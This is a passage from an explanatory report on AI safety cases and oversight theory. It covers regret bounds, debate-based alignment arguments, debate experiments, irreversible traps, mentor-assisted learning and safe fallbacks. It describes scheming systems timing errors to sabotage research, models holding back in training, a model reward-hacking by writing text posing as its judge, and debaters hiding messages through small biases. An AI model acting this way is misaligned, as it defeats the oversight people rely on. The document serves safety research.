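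Even the useful bound is low mainly because $r$ is small. A million decisions that each cause a loss of at most a millionth of $V$ can't cause a total loss of more than $V$, whatever the system does. Learning lowers that limit by a factor of $\sqrt{T}/k$, which is only 10 here. If retraining took effect after 1,000 decisions instead of 100, the regret bound would be no better than this worst case. For convex problems, treating each batch of $k$ decisions as a single decision with a loss of at most $rk$ gives a tighter bound. There are $T/k$ batches, so the regret is of order $rk\sqrt{T/k} = r\sqrt{kT}$. That is 1 per cent of $V$ when $r$ is a millionth of $V$, but 10 times $V$ when $r$ is a thousandth of $V$.

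The length of deployment matters too. The average regret per decision shrinks as $T$ grows, which is why Christiano expects the gap to become small eventually, but the total regret keeps growing. If $V$ and $r$ stay fixed, the bound of 10 per cent becomes 100 per cent after 100 million decisions. The argument therefore becomes more convincing over time to a regulator who limits harm per decision, but less convincing to one who limits harm over the system's lifetime.

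The maintenance agent belongs in the table's second row. An accident costs 1,000 points, about a thousandth of the year's total, and one bad action can cause an accident. Putting $\varepsilon = rk\sqrt{T}$ into the inequality for harm allows 100,000 extra accidents a year. A heavier weight on accidents wouldn't help, because $r$ rises with it. If $h$ is the most expected harm that one decision can add, then $r$ is at least $wh$, and the regret term allows at least

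$$\frac{r k\sqrt{T}}{w} \ge h k \sqrt{T}$$

units of extra harm. To keep this under 0.1 accidents a year, $h$ must be below one in a million. In other words, no action the agent could possibly take may have more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a serious accident. This is an absolute claim, and engineers have to establish it by restricting what the agent can do before the regret argument can begin.

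Christiano also assumed a perfect objective, so the argument doesn't cover errors in the reward. He warned that the setting can still be dangerous if people don't understand what the AI is doing, because things could get worse through many small steps, none of which looks serious.

### The debate safety case

The fullest written safety case of this form is *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which the UK AI Security Institute published in May 2025. It addresses the problem Christiano set aside, which is how to reward a system correctly when its work is too hard for people to check.

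In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue about an answer, a human judge decides who wins, and training rewards the winner. The debaters narrow the dispute until the judge can settle it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that submits a large change to a program. Its opponent claims first that one function returns a wrong value, then that one step in the function is at fault, and finally that the program uses a different version of a library from the one in the documentation, so the judge only has to check the version.

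Buhl and colleagues imagine a slightly superhuman system that does AI research inside an AI company. One copy answers researchers' questions but cannot run code. Another works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre. Every answer and action goes through debate, and the developers retrain the system every $k$ steps. A version of the model trained as a checker also debates the finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. The main danger in the sketch is sabotage, such as faked data or a deliberately misleading experiment.

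The argument has four claims. Here $\beta'$ is the system's error rate after training, and $\beta$ is a slightly higher rate that allows for drift.

| Claim | Kind | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game | Relative | Neither debater could do much better with another policy |
| At such an equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a fraction $\beta'$ of cases | Absolute | Debate reproduces a process that finds the truth |
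| In use, the error rate stays below $\beta$ | Absolute | Continued training on the same reward |
| An error rate of $\beta$ cannot lead to an unacceptable outcome | Absolute | Serious harm takes many bad actions |

In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk from the previous month, Pfau (2025) explains why the institute chose this structure. Tests can't cover every case in advance, and proving that a model always obeys a specification seems infeasible. The institute therefore hopes to prove that the debate game is safe at equilibrium and to collect evidence that training has reached that equilibrium.

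### Where the argument becomes absolute

Equilibrium is relative. It means only that neither player has a much better option, which can be true even in a game that rewards lying. Buhl and colleagues make the argument absolute by claiming that the players at equilibrium are mostly right.

The sketch derives its limit on harm by comparing debate with an exhaustive process that would be infeasible to run, in which a human judge settles every branch of every possible argument and counterargument. It first has to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, which is another relative claim. It then has to show that the exhaustive process is mostly right. This last step corresponds to $H(\pi_c)$ in the inequality for harm, and it depends largely on the judges. Their random mistakes should average out over training, but systematic ones would not. The structure of debate can also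 mislead judges, because a judge who sees only the end of one branch will not notice if a debater defines a term differently in another.

Buhl and colleagues put the result in a footnote as a regret bound with two terms,

$$r k\sqrt{T} + r\beta' T.$$

The extra term is the harm from errors that remain at equilibrium. With $r$ at a millionth of $V$ and $\beta'$ at 1 per cent, it adds 1 per cent of $V$ to the earlier 10 per cent. But it grows in proportion to $T$, so the two terms are equal after 100 million decisions, and beyond that the extra term is larger. Retraining can't remove these errors, because the developers retrain on the same flawed judgments.

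The developer must then show that a low error rate limits harm. Suppose a run in the datacentre consists of 10,000 actions, the error rate is 0.1 per cent, and sabotage would take 50 bad actions. The average run then contains 10 errors, and if errors were independent, a run with 50 would almost never happen. Buhl and colleagues treat each error as the worst the system could do, rather than as a harmless accident. But a scheming system could still choose when to err. It could make no errors in four runs out of five and 50 in the fifth, and still average 10. The developer therefore needs a limit on the errors in each run, which is harder to establish than a limit on the average. The number of actions needed for sabotage may also fall as the system becomes more capable.

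The sketch leaves the evidence boxes for several claims empty, including the claim that small changes in the inputs to an argument won't change its conclusion. Nobody knows how to guarantee that models don't hold back in training, and Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgment to be among the hardest parts to secure. They conclude that nobody can yet make a strong alignment argument on this basis, though they hope better techniques will change that.

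### Proofs since the sketch

The sketch relied on a forthcoming protocol to deal with obfuscated arguments, in which a debater hides a flaw where neither side can find it. Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. The debater splits the possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. Both sides can use a quick test to show that the number has a factor, but neither can work out which range it is in. The honest opponent loses because they can't point to the false claim.

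In the new protocol, prover-estimator debate, a prover breaks the argument into subclaims and an estimator gives each a probability. The prover must then choose a probability that is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If one of ten subclaims is false and nobody knows which, the estimator can call each 90 per cent likely, and the prover can't exploit this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win with a suitable argument, and that an estimator with enough extra computation can on average defeat a dishonest one.

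They also prove a version of the step from equilibrium to truth. Let $d$ be the number of levels in the argument and $s$ its sensitivity to errors in the subclaims. For example, if two-thirds of studies support a drug, the claim that most do has a sensitivity of 4. If both players are within

$$\frac{x}{s^{\,d+1}}$$

of their best possible payoffs, the prover answers correctly with a probability above $1 - 5x$. All but a similarly small fraction of questions must also have arguments that the prover can carry through and that don't depend too delicately on any subclaim.

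This is the link the safety case needs, but it requires a great deal of training. With five levels and a sensitivity of 4, an error rate below 5 per cent requires $x = 0.01$. Payoffs, which range from −1 to 1, must then be within $0.01/4^6$, or about 2.4 millionths, of the best possible. The estimator's extra computation grows with the inverse square of this tolerance, about 170 billion here. That figure comes from one method of proof, and a better method might reduce it. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined sensitivity. Three of the paper's authors found and repaired the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

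Lechner and colleagues prove a simpler link between regret and mistakes in November 2026. They study debaters who have to learn what convinces the judge. If the judge is never wrong, then over any number of rounds

$$\text{wrong answers} \le \text{proposer's regret} + \text{responder's regret}.$$

Exactly one debater loses each round. When the proposer makes an argument that nobody could refute, the answer is correct, and the responder's loss doesn't count as regret because it was unavoidable. Every other round adds one to a debater's regret, so the number of wrong answers is at most the two debaters' total regret. This relative guarantee becomes an absolute one with no added error term, because the judge is infallible and the comparator's error rate is therefore zero.

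Low regret may still be unachievable. Lechner and colleagues construct a case in which two competing debaters, each minimising their worst-case regret, can get half of all answers wrong, while two cooperating debaters would make at most one mistake.

Judge errors do more damage than the usual split between excess and total risk would suggest. If learning with a perfect judge takes $d$ mistakes, then $m$ wrong verdicts can cause on the order of $md$ mistakes, whereas ordinary online learning would make about $m$ plus a regret term. With $d$ at 20, a judge who is wrong 1 per cent of the time could leave the system wrong about 20 per cent of the time, ignoring constants, and more rounds wouldn't lower that rate. This is the worst case, in which the judge's errors fall where they do the most harm. A safety case that assumes adversarial behaviour has to allow for that case, so it can't infer a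 low rate of system error from a low rate of judge error.

### Experiments with debate

The best evidence that debate training helps comes from Google DeepMind. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on difficult maths problems with a weaker model as judge. Without an opponent, the model learned to fool the judge, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Well before the middle of training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained text written as if by the judge or a critic. When the same model also trained as a critic, the judge remained reliable for much longer.

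| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6 per cent |
| Judge and critic | 74.7 per cent |
| Rewards based on the correct answers | 77.3 per cent |

Debate therefore recovered about 45 per cent of the gap between the judge and the correct answers, which is a relative result. In absolute terms, the model was still wrong on a quarter of the problems, and any incorrect answer is an error under the safety case. That figure doesn't estimate $\beta'$, because hard maths problems aren't the intended use, but it shows how much the relative and absolute measures can differ.

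Kenton and colleagues also played each debater against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. Both debaters seemed to have stopped improving after about 40 per cent of training, which is evidence that training reached a local equilibrium. The remaining gap to the 77.3 per cent suggests either that the players missed a better equilibrium or that the game, with this judge, doesn't fully reward correct answers. In early trials, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, until the researchers limited its critiques to 150 words. They believe that training with debate will teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players. They also discuss a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, which raised accuracy but produced critics that deceived the judge.

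Prover-estimator debate itself has fared worse. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a small, one-billion-parameter language model to play it on questions about long texts. Training produced strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses, or play that conveyed no information, instead of truthful reasoning. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and not merely to the model's size. The experiment can't establish whether they are right, because the model may have been too weak to play the game at all. In the untrained baseline, the estimator sometimes failed to output a valid probability. Still, the result illustrates that training may not find the equilibria a theorem describes.

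*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of repeating them. A developer could test both conditions before relying on debate. Elasky and colleagues found that extra rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, but they helped in Kenton and colleagues' experiment when the judge was especially weak.

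*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a debate. Hearing from a single AI adviser didn't help. Weighted voting among several judges raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that could be chance. The human judges were laypeople, the topics were deliberately unfamiliar, and about half of the judges started with a false belief, so experts might do much better. Debate clearly improved on what people believed before, but an error rate of 42 per cent is still far too high for the safety case.

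### Harm that the debate doesn't score

A system can also do harm while winning its debates honestly. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that many arguments can support the same correct verdict. A debater arguing that a bridge is unsafe could choose evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance, whether or not the judge needs to consider maintenance.

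The model uses a debate in which one debater reports a probability in each round and adds a small bias $\Delta$ to every report, upwards or downwards depending on a hidden message. Below a certain size, the bias barely affects the chance of winning. But the information it conveys over $T$ rounds grows at least in proportion to $\Delta^2 T$, until the whole message has been conveyed. A bias one-tenth as large needs 100 times as many rounds to convey the same information.

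This is the case where the weight in the inequality for harm is zero. The debater can get the same debate score as its comparator and still differ from it in ways the score doesn't measure. Pfau raised the same worry about a research assistant that gives only reasonable answers but steers its users away from one line of research.

Holland and colleagues suggest that the opponent add up the deviations over a window of rounds, because a bias too small to detect in one round becomes detectable in the sum. By their theorems, catching the largest biases that single-round checks miss takes a window of about 256 rounds, and catching biases a tenth of that size takes about 25,600. The check works only against this kind of bias, and the judge has to do more work as the window grows.

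### Extending the argument to higher stakes

Buhl and colleagues accept that the low-stakes assumption probably fails for the most dangerous systems. Some important uses might still satisfy it, such as having early advanced systems do alignment research under careful restrictions. For other uses, they offer two tentative ideas.

One approach is to apply debate to candidate actions before the system carries any of them out. A bad candidate does no harm if the debate rejects it, and the developer can generate many candidates to reduce the regret further. Buhl and colleagues think this might be enough to control the error rate in use, but that it would only partly support the claim that the remaining errors are harmless. How much this helps depends largely on whether the errors are independent. If the judge has a blind spot, a larger pool of candidates also gives the system more chances to find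 an action that exploits it.

The other idea is to reuse the evidence about training. To show that a model isn't holding back, developers may need a tool that finds situations where it would behave badly. They could use the same tool to build training data that closely resemble real use, so that the model encounters fewer unfamiliar situations after deployment. Buhl and colleagues also think it plausible that human judges make fewer mistakes when the consequences are more severe, in which case the errors they miss would mostly be minor. None of the experiments described here tested this. If this is true, a developer could set a much lower limit on severe errors than on errors in general, but would need to test the judges separately on severe cases.

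## Testing the argument where one mistake cannot be undone

The debate safety case needs a low-stakes setting, but AI agents already work outside such settings. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that 75 per cent of the unsafe actions in its sample of agent runs were irreversible. The most common were overwriting files, deleting data and destroying databases. A backup can undo some of these, but it cannot undo harm to a patient or the bursting of a pressure vessel. When a mistake cannot be undone, a system can have very low regret and still be certain to cause a disaster.

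### How an average hides disasters

Suppose an agent behaves perfectly except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, when it causes a disaster that costs one unit. Its average regret after $T$ steps is

$$\frac{R_T}{T} = \frac{\lfloor \log_2 T \rfloor + 1}{T},$$

which goes to zero as $T$ grows. After a million steps the agent has caused 20 disasters, and its average regret is 0.00002. After a billion steps it has caused 30, and the average is 0.00000003. By the usual standard of learning theory, this agent learns extremely well.

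At the plant, it would cause 20 serious accidents in its first year and another about 18 days into its second. After that, the gap between accidents would keep doubling, but the average would take about 290 years to fall to the limit of 0.1 accidents a year. These figures assume that the plant survives the first accident.

The disasters can also get worse over time. If the disaster at step $t$ causes a loss of $\sqrt{t}$, the total loss after a million steps is about 2,470 and the largest single loss is 724. The average regret is 0.0025 and still goes to zero, although the losses from later disasters have no upper limit.

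### A control problem with an exact answer

In *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, published in August 2026, Dimitar Ho proves that regret and worst-case safety can come apart completely, using a problem simple enough to solve exactly. Let $x_t$ be how far the pressure in a vessel is from its target at step $t$. The pressure starts on target, so $x_0 = 0$, and then follows

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t + w_t.$$

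Here $u_t$ is the controller's correction, which it sets after measuring $x_t$, and $w_t$ is an outside disturbance between −1 and 1. The number $a$ describes how the vessel responds. If $a$ is 2, for example, a deviation doubles at every step unless the controller acts. The only information the controller has about $a$ is that it is constant and lies between $-D$ and $D$, so $D$ measures the controller's uncertainty about the system.

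The goal is to keep the largest deviation that ever occurs as small as possible, whatever $a$ and the disturbances turn out to be. The best worst-case peak that any controller can guarantee is exactly

$$1 + D.$$

No controller can do better against an opponent who picks the disturbances and delays choosing $a$ for as long as the evidence allows. The deviation starts at zero, so $a$ has no effect on the first step and the controller learns nothing about it. The opponent's first disturbance pushes the deviation to a size of at least 1. The controller must then choose a correction without knowing even the sign of $a$. The opponent sets $a$ to $D$ or $-D$, whichever makes the vessel push in the same direction as the correction, and adds a disturbance of 1 in that direction. The deviation is then at least $D + 1$.

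The best controller tracks the range of values of $a$ that fit the data and acts as if $a$ were the midpoint of that range. Each observation narrows $a$ to a window of width $2/|x_t|$, so larger deviations narrow it more. With $D = 5$, the deviation goes from 0 to 1 to 6 in the worst case. A jump to 6 is possible only if $a$ is exactly 5, which identifies $a$ and lets the controller keep every later deviation within 1. This supports an absolute claim that a vessel able to withstand a deviation of 10 will not burst, provided that $D$ is at most 5 and no disturbance exceeds 1.

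### Low regret with an unlimited peak

Suppose a designer takes this controller and adds deliberate jolts, or probes, at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, each larger than the last and without any limit on their size. Count a mistake whenever the deviation exceeds 1 by more than a small margin. A controller that knew $a$ would make no mistakes, so the number of mistakes is the regret. Each later probe causes at most three, because the huge deviation reveals $a$ almost exactly and the controller recovers at once. Therefore

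$$R_T \le C + 3 \times (\text{number of probes by step } T),$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on $T$. After a million steps the regret is at most about 60 plus $C$, and it grows only as the logarithm of $T$. But the deviations grow without limit, so any real vessel would eventually burst.

Counting mistakes gives a deviation of 2 the same weight as one of 10,000, but the problem remains even if we add up the sizes of the deviations instead. If the probes grow in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$ and their spacing keeps doubling, regret grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, and the peak is still unlimited.

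By this second measure, the controller with the best possible peak can look terrible. Suppose $a$ is 1 and the only disturbance is a push of $1/(D+1)$ at the start. The deviation then stays where it is unless the controller corrects it. It is so small that each observation narrows $a$ only to a window of width $2(D+1)$, which covers the whole original range. The controller therefore learns nothing, keeps its estimate of $a$ at zero and makes no correction. A controller that knew $a$ would have removed the deviation immediately. The regret is

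$$R_T = \frac{T-1}{D+1}.$$

With $D = 5$, the vessel is never in danger, but the deviation stays at one-sixth forever, and the regret after a million steps is about 166,667.

| Measure, with $D = 5$ | Peak-optimal controller | Controller with growing probes |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case peak | 6 | Unlimited |
| Regret in mistakes | Bounded, however long it runs | Grows with the number of probes |
| Regret in total deviation | Grows in proportion to $T$, to about 166,667 after a million steps | Grows as $\sqrt{T}$ |

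In Ho's simulations of 80 different attacks, the probing controller's regret in total deviation never exceeded $34.2\sqrt{T}$, or about 34,000 at a million steps, which is a fifth of the peak-optimal controller's figure. But the last probe before the millionth step is larger than 7,000, so the pressure can go more than a thousand times as far off target as it can under the peak-optimal controller.

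Some common ways of learning about an unknown system also raise the worst-case peak. With $D = 5$, a single probe of size 1 before the controller has any information raises the peak from 6 to at least 11. A controller that explores for a while and then fixes its estimate for good can't guarantee a peak below 11. If its probes at rest never exceed the largest disturbance, it can't guarantee any finite peak, because the disturbances can cancel the probes exactly, so it learns nothing. Always acting on one end of the plausible range, as some "optimistic" methods do, leads to a worst-case peak of at least 19.

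The setting is very narrow. It has one quantity, which the controller measures exactly, and one unknown number that never changes. Corrections can be any size and carry no penalty. If $a$ could change from step to step, no controller could guarantee a finite peak once $D$ reached 1. For systems with $n$ quantities, Ho conjectures that the best peak grows roughly as $D^n$, but the exact value is unknown.

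One counterexample is enough to refute the general claim that low regret implies a safe peak, so the developer of a low-regret controller has to bound its peak by a separate argument. The counterexample does not show that ordinary low-regret controllers are dangerous, since no engineer would add ever-larger jolts on purpose.

### Why no learner can avoid every trap

In the control problem, the controller can always bring the pressure back. Traps, which are states from which no later action can recover the lost value, pose a more basic difficulty. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, explains it with an example that can be pictured as two unlabelled valves. In one plant, opening valve A earns a point at every step, while opening valve B wrecks the plant, which earns nothing from then on. In another plant, the valves are reversed.

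Suppose the agent opens valve A first with probability $p$. Over $T$ steps, it loses on average about $(1-p)T$ points in the plant where A is safe, and at least $pT$ in the plant where B is safe. These losses add up to about $T$ or more, so in at least one plant the agent loses, on average, at least about half of what it could have earned. More data can't help, because the agent gets its first data by opening a valve.

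The example has no third option, such as leaving both valves alone and calling an engineer. An agent that knows such an option is safe can avoid the dilemma, but it has to know this before it starts learning.

Most theorems about low regret in reinforcement learning exclude traps by assumption. Some assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, and some assume that the world resets after each episode. Others compare the agent only with the best policy from its current situation, so the losses from earlier mistakes don't count. Kosoy points out that algorithms with low regret in this last sense eventually enter every trap they encounter if they work in a broad enough class of environments.

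### Agents that try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a stronger version of this result in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. Their theorem covers strongly asymptotically optimal agents, which eventually close the gap to the best policy in every computable environment. This standard also measures the gap from the agent's current situation, so it is less demanding than requiring low regret from the start.

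Leike and Hutter had listed this standard as one that no policy can meet, but the proof for that claim covered only agents that never act at random. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) then presented an agent, Inq, that meets the standard if it looks only a bounded distance ahead. Inq is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more.

Cohen and colleagues prove that any such agent tries everything, over and over. Suppose the agent has switched off a relief valve nine times and never does so again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives the maximum reward forever once the valve has been switched off a tenth time. The agent must approach the best value in every computable environment, including this one, so it has to switch the valve off a tenth time, and the same reasoning then applies to the eleventh.

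If each attempt has at least a probability $q$ of destroying the agent, the chance of surviving $m$ attempts is at most

$$(1-q)^m.$$

With $q$ at 1 per cent, the agent's chance of surviving is 37 per cent after 100 attempts and 0.004 per cent after 1,000. So with probability 1, the agent either destroys itself or eventually has no recognisable opportunity to do so. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power before it could no longer destroy itself.

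The theorem assumes that the true environment has no "heaven", a situation where the agent can keep getting close to the maximum reward forever. Without this assumption, an agent that had found heaven could stop exploring. A similar theorem covers agents that approach the best value only on average over time. For these agents, the event either happens or stops being regularly accessible.

The result applies to any event, not only the agent's destruction. If the event is an explosion, an agent that keeps exploring will cause one unless explosions become inaccessible. A good interlock is meant to make them inaccessible, and plant engineers would not call an agent behind one incapacitated. The theorem also gives no time by which the disaster must happen. It concerns agents that treat every computable environment as possible, whereas a real agent begins with training that makes most of these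 environments seem absurd.

A sensible agent may give up on asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that can always take a reward of 0.5, or try a second action that gives no reward at first but may give 1 from some unknown time onwards. Under the agent's initial beliefs, trying the second action once at the start raises its expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed try at step 100, another try would be worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops. It may miss a better reward forever, but it no longer takes risks to look for one.

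### Letting an advisor take the risky steps

Kosoy gives the agent an advisor. At each step the agent can act by itself or delegate the action to the advisor and watch what happens. The advisor must be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that enters a trap and that in every state it has at least a small probability of taking the best long-term action.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and what the advisor does. It regularly picks one at random, weighted by its current belief in each, and follows the best policy under that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe under all of them, because a sane advisor never enters a trap. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the advisor.

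Kosoy sets the time horizon with a discount factor $\gamma$, so the agent looks ahead about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. The regret, as a share of the best possible value, is on the order of $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, and the number of delegations is on the order of $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. Ignoring constants, an agent that looks a million steps ahead would lose about 3 per cent of the best possible value and delegate about 32 times.

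However, the regret bound also grows as $N^{3/2}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses. With only ten hypotheses, this factor alone raises the 3 per cent to 100 per cent, so the bound no longer rules anything out.

Even the 3 per cent bound on lost value is a weak safety guarantee. An agent that falls into a trap at the start can lose all the value, so the bound allows up to a 3 per cent chance of that happening. Some risk remains because the agent drops hypotheses that come to look very unlikely, and one of these may be true. Reducing the bound to one in a million would require an agent that looks $10^{24}$ steps ahead, still ignoring constants.

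Cohen and colleagues propose a similar agent, Mentee, which handles a much wider class of environments by letting a mentor do its exploring. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero. In a simulated grid where each square had a 20 per cent chance of containing a permanent trap, Mentee deferred on about 7 per cent of steps. It outscored three asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq, and the mentor, which knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. The proof doesn't cover safety as a whole, because Mentee explores safely if the mentor does but could still enter a trap while acting on a mistaken belief.

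### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, make catastrophe itself the thing to minimise. Let $\mu_t$ be the probability that the agent avoids catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened yet. Its probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of these, and regret is the difference between the mentor's product and the agent's:

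$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(\text{mentor}) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(\text{agent}).$$

This regret is a difference between two total probabilities, so disasters can't be obscured by averaging. The goal is for the regret to go to zero as $T$ grows, while the agent asks the mentor about a shrinking share of steps.

In general this is impossible. Suppose situations fall into 10,000 groups, each with its own safe action, and the agent has asked about only 1,000 of them. It has to guess in the other 9,000 and gets about half of them wrong. On average, a wrong action has only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. But over a million steps the agent takes about 450,000 wrong actions, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000. A mentor who knew the safe actions would never cause a catastrophe. The theorem generalises this example by showing that if the share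 of steps on which an agent asks for help goes to zero, its worst-case regret goes to 1.

Two further premises make the problem solvable. The mentor's policy must belong to a class that an ordinary online learner could learn, and similar situations must carry similar risks. Under the second premise, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization, using the mentor's action from one situation in another adds a risk of at most $K$ times the distance between the two situations.

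The agent then mostly follows a standard learning algorithm. Before it acts, it looks for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose the same action. If even that one is too different, it asks for help. The learning algorithm limits how many wrong actions the agent takes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each can be. With two possible actions, the expected regret is at most on the order of

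$$\frac{dK}{\sigma}\,T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T,$$

and the expected number of questions is at most on the order of

$$T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}\Big(\frac{d}{\sigma}\log T + \rho^{\,n}\Big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of measurements that describe a situation, $d$ is the complexity of the mentor's class of policies, and $\rho$ is the greatest distance between two situations. The quantity $\sigma$ is smaller when situations can bunch together in a few places.

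Both bounds deteriorate quickly as $n$ grows. For a million steps, the powers of $T$ alone give the following values.

| Measurements per situation | Regret | Questions to the mentor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 250,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 970,000 |

A modern AI model may represent a situation with thousands of numbers, and with that many, these bounds guarantee almost nothing. The bounds cover the worst case. A real task may have a much simpler structure, but a developer would need evidence of that structure before relying on the bounds.

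The mentor's own safety sets a minimum that no amount of learning removes from the guarantee. By the definition of regret,

$$P(\text{agent causes catastrophe}) = P(\text{mentor would cause one}) + \mathbb{E}[R_T].$$

Suppose the plant's human crew is the mentor and any serious accident counts as a catastrophe. At 0.08 accidents a year, the crew has about a 7.7 per cent chance of causing at least one in a year. The limit of 0.1 a year corresponds to 9.5 per cent, which leaves 1.8 percentage points for the agent's regret. Only one value in the table is that small, the 0.01 for a single measurement, and it would require the crew to answer 100,000 questions a year. If the crew caused 0.3 accidents a year, the guarantee would exceed the limit however small the agent's regret was. Plaut and colleagues recommend a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that it may be better not to use AI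 at all where no such mentor exists.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the method to agents that have to do useful work as well as avoid catastrophe. They compare the total reward of the agent and the mentor from the same starting point, with each following its own path, so an agent that wrecks the plant in its first week loses the reward from every later week. They prove that the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than $T$, even when some actions are irreversible and the agent never sees the same situation twice. Kosoy's proof needs a finite number of states, but it allows for an agent that becomes better than its advisor, while the 2025 result guarantees only that the agent's performance comes close to its mentor's.

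### Keeping a safe fallback

A developer can also give the agent a cautious policy to fall back on. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, present a method called SOOPER that keeps harm separate from reward and limits it directly. At every step, the method adds the harm so far to a pessimistic estimate of the harm that would follow if the agent took its proposed action and then handed over to the fallback. The agent may act only if

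$$\text{harm so far} + \text{pessimistic estimate of harm to come} < L.$$

The fallback takes over if an action's estimated harm would push the accumulated total over the limit. With a limit of 0.1 and accumulated harm of 0.03, an action with an estimated harm of 0.05 can go ahead because the total would be 0.08, while one with an estimated harm of 0.08 triggers the fallback because the total would be 0.11.

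The estimate includes a penalty for uncertainty, so the fallback takes over early when the agent has little data about its surroundings. As the agent collects more data, the penalty shrinks and it can do more. The agent practises risky behaviour only inside a learned model of the world, where each run ends whenever the fallback would have taken over.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected harm stays within the limit in every episode, including those at the start of learning. The agent's cumulative regret, the total reward it loses relative to the best policy that meets the limit, grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Extra reward can't offset extra harm, whereas it could when a single score combined the two. In tests on standard simulated tasks, the method was safer and performed better than its rivals, and it also worked on real hardware.

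The safety half of this result depends on the premise that the fallback already meets the limit under every model of the world that fits the initial data, not on low regret. The proof also requires a model whose stated uncertainty is reliable, random noise of a known kind, and known limits on how abruptly the world can respond to an action. If the developer is wrong about the fallback, the agent may hand over control to a policy that causes the accident.

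The proof also assumes that the world resets after each episode, which is a problem if an accident can destroy the plant. The limit applies to expected harm per episode, so its strictness depends on how long an episode lasts. If each accident counts as one unit of harm, a limit of 0.1 allows a 10 per cent chance of an accident in every episode. With one episode a year, this matches the plant's limit, but with one episode a day it would allow an average of about 36 accidents a year.

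A fallback may still be much easier to assure than the agent. At many plants it could be a short program that stops the machine and calls the crew, and engineers can test such a program far more thoroughly than a large neural network. Where stopping is not safe, the developer has to find another fallback and show that it meets the limit.

The developer also has to show that the agent will hand over or ask for help in time. Current agents are poor at recognising danger by themselves. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, agents acknowledged no risk in 97 per cent of their unsafe actions. Noticing a mistake barely helped them recover. On computer-use tasks, they recovered from 18 per cent of first mistakes when they noticed them and 16 per cent when they didn't.

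A rule outside the agent is therefore a better trigger for requesting approval than the agent's own judgment. If engineers can show that only the 2,000 yearly jobs on pressurised lines could cause a serious accident, an interlock can require the crew's approval for each of them. The crew would then make five or six decisions a day instead of answering 100,000 questions a year, or about 270 a day.

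## Limiting harm relative to a policy already trusted

Requiring the crew's approval works if engineers can list the dangerous jobs in advance. If they can't, a developer can keep the agent's behavior close to what the crew would do on every job. The developer then compares the agent with a policy that people already trust, not with the best possible one, and tries to show that the agent can't be much more harmful than the crew.

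### Choosing among the crew's own actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent of this kind, the quantilizer, in a 2016 workshop paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, such as the actions a crew member might take, weighted by how likely each is. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$. With $q = 1$ it imitates the crew, and as $q$ approaches zero it becomes an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action.

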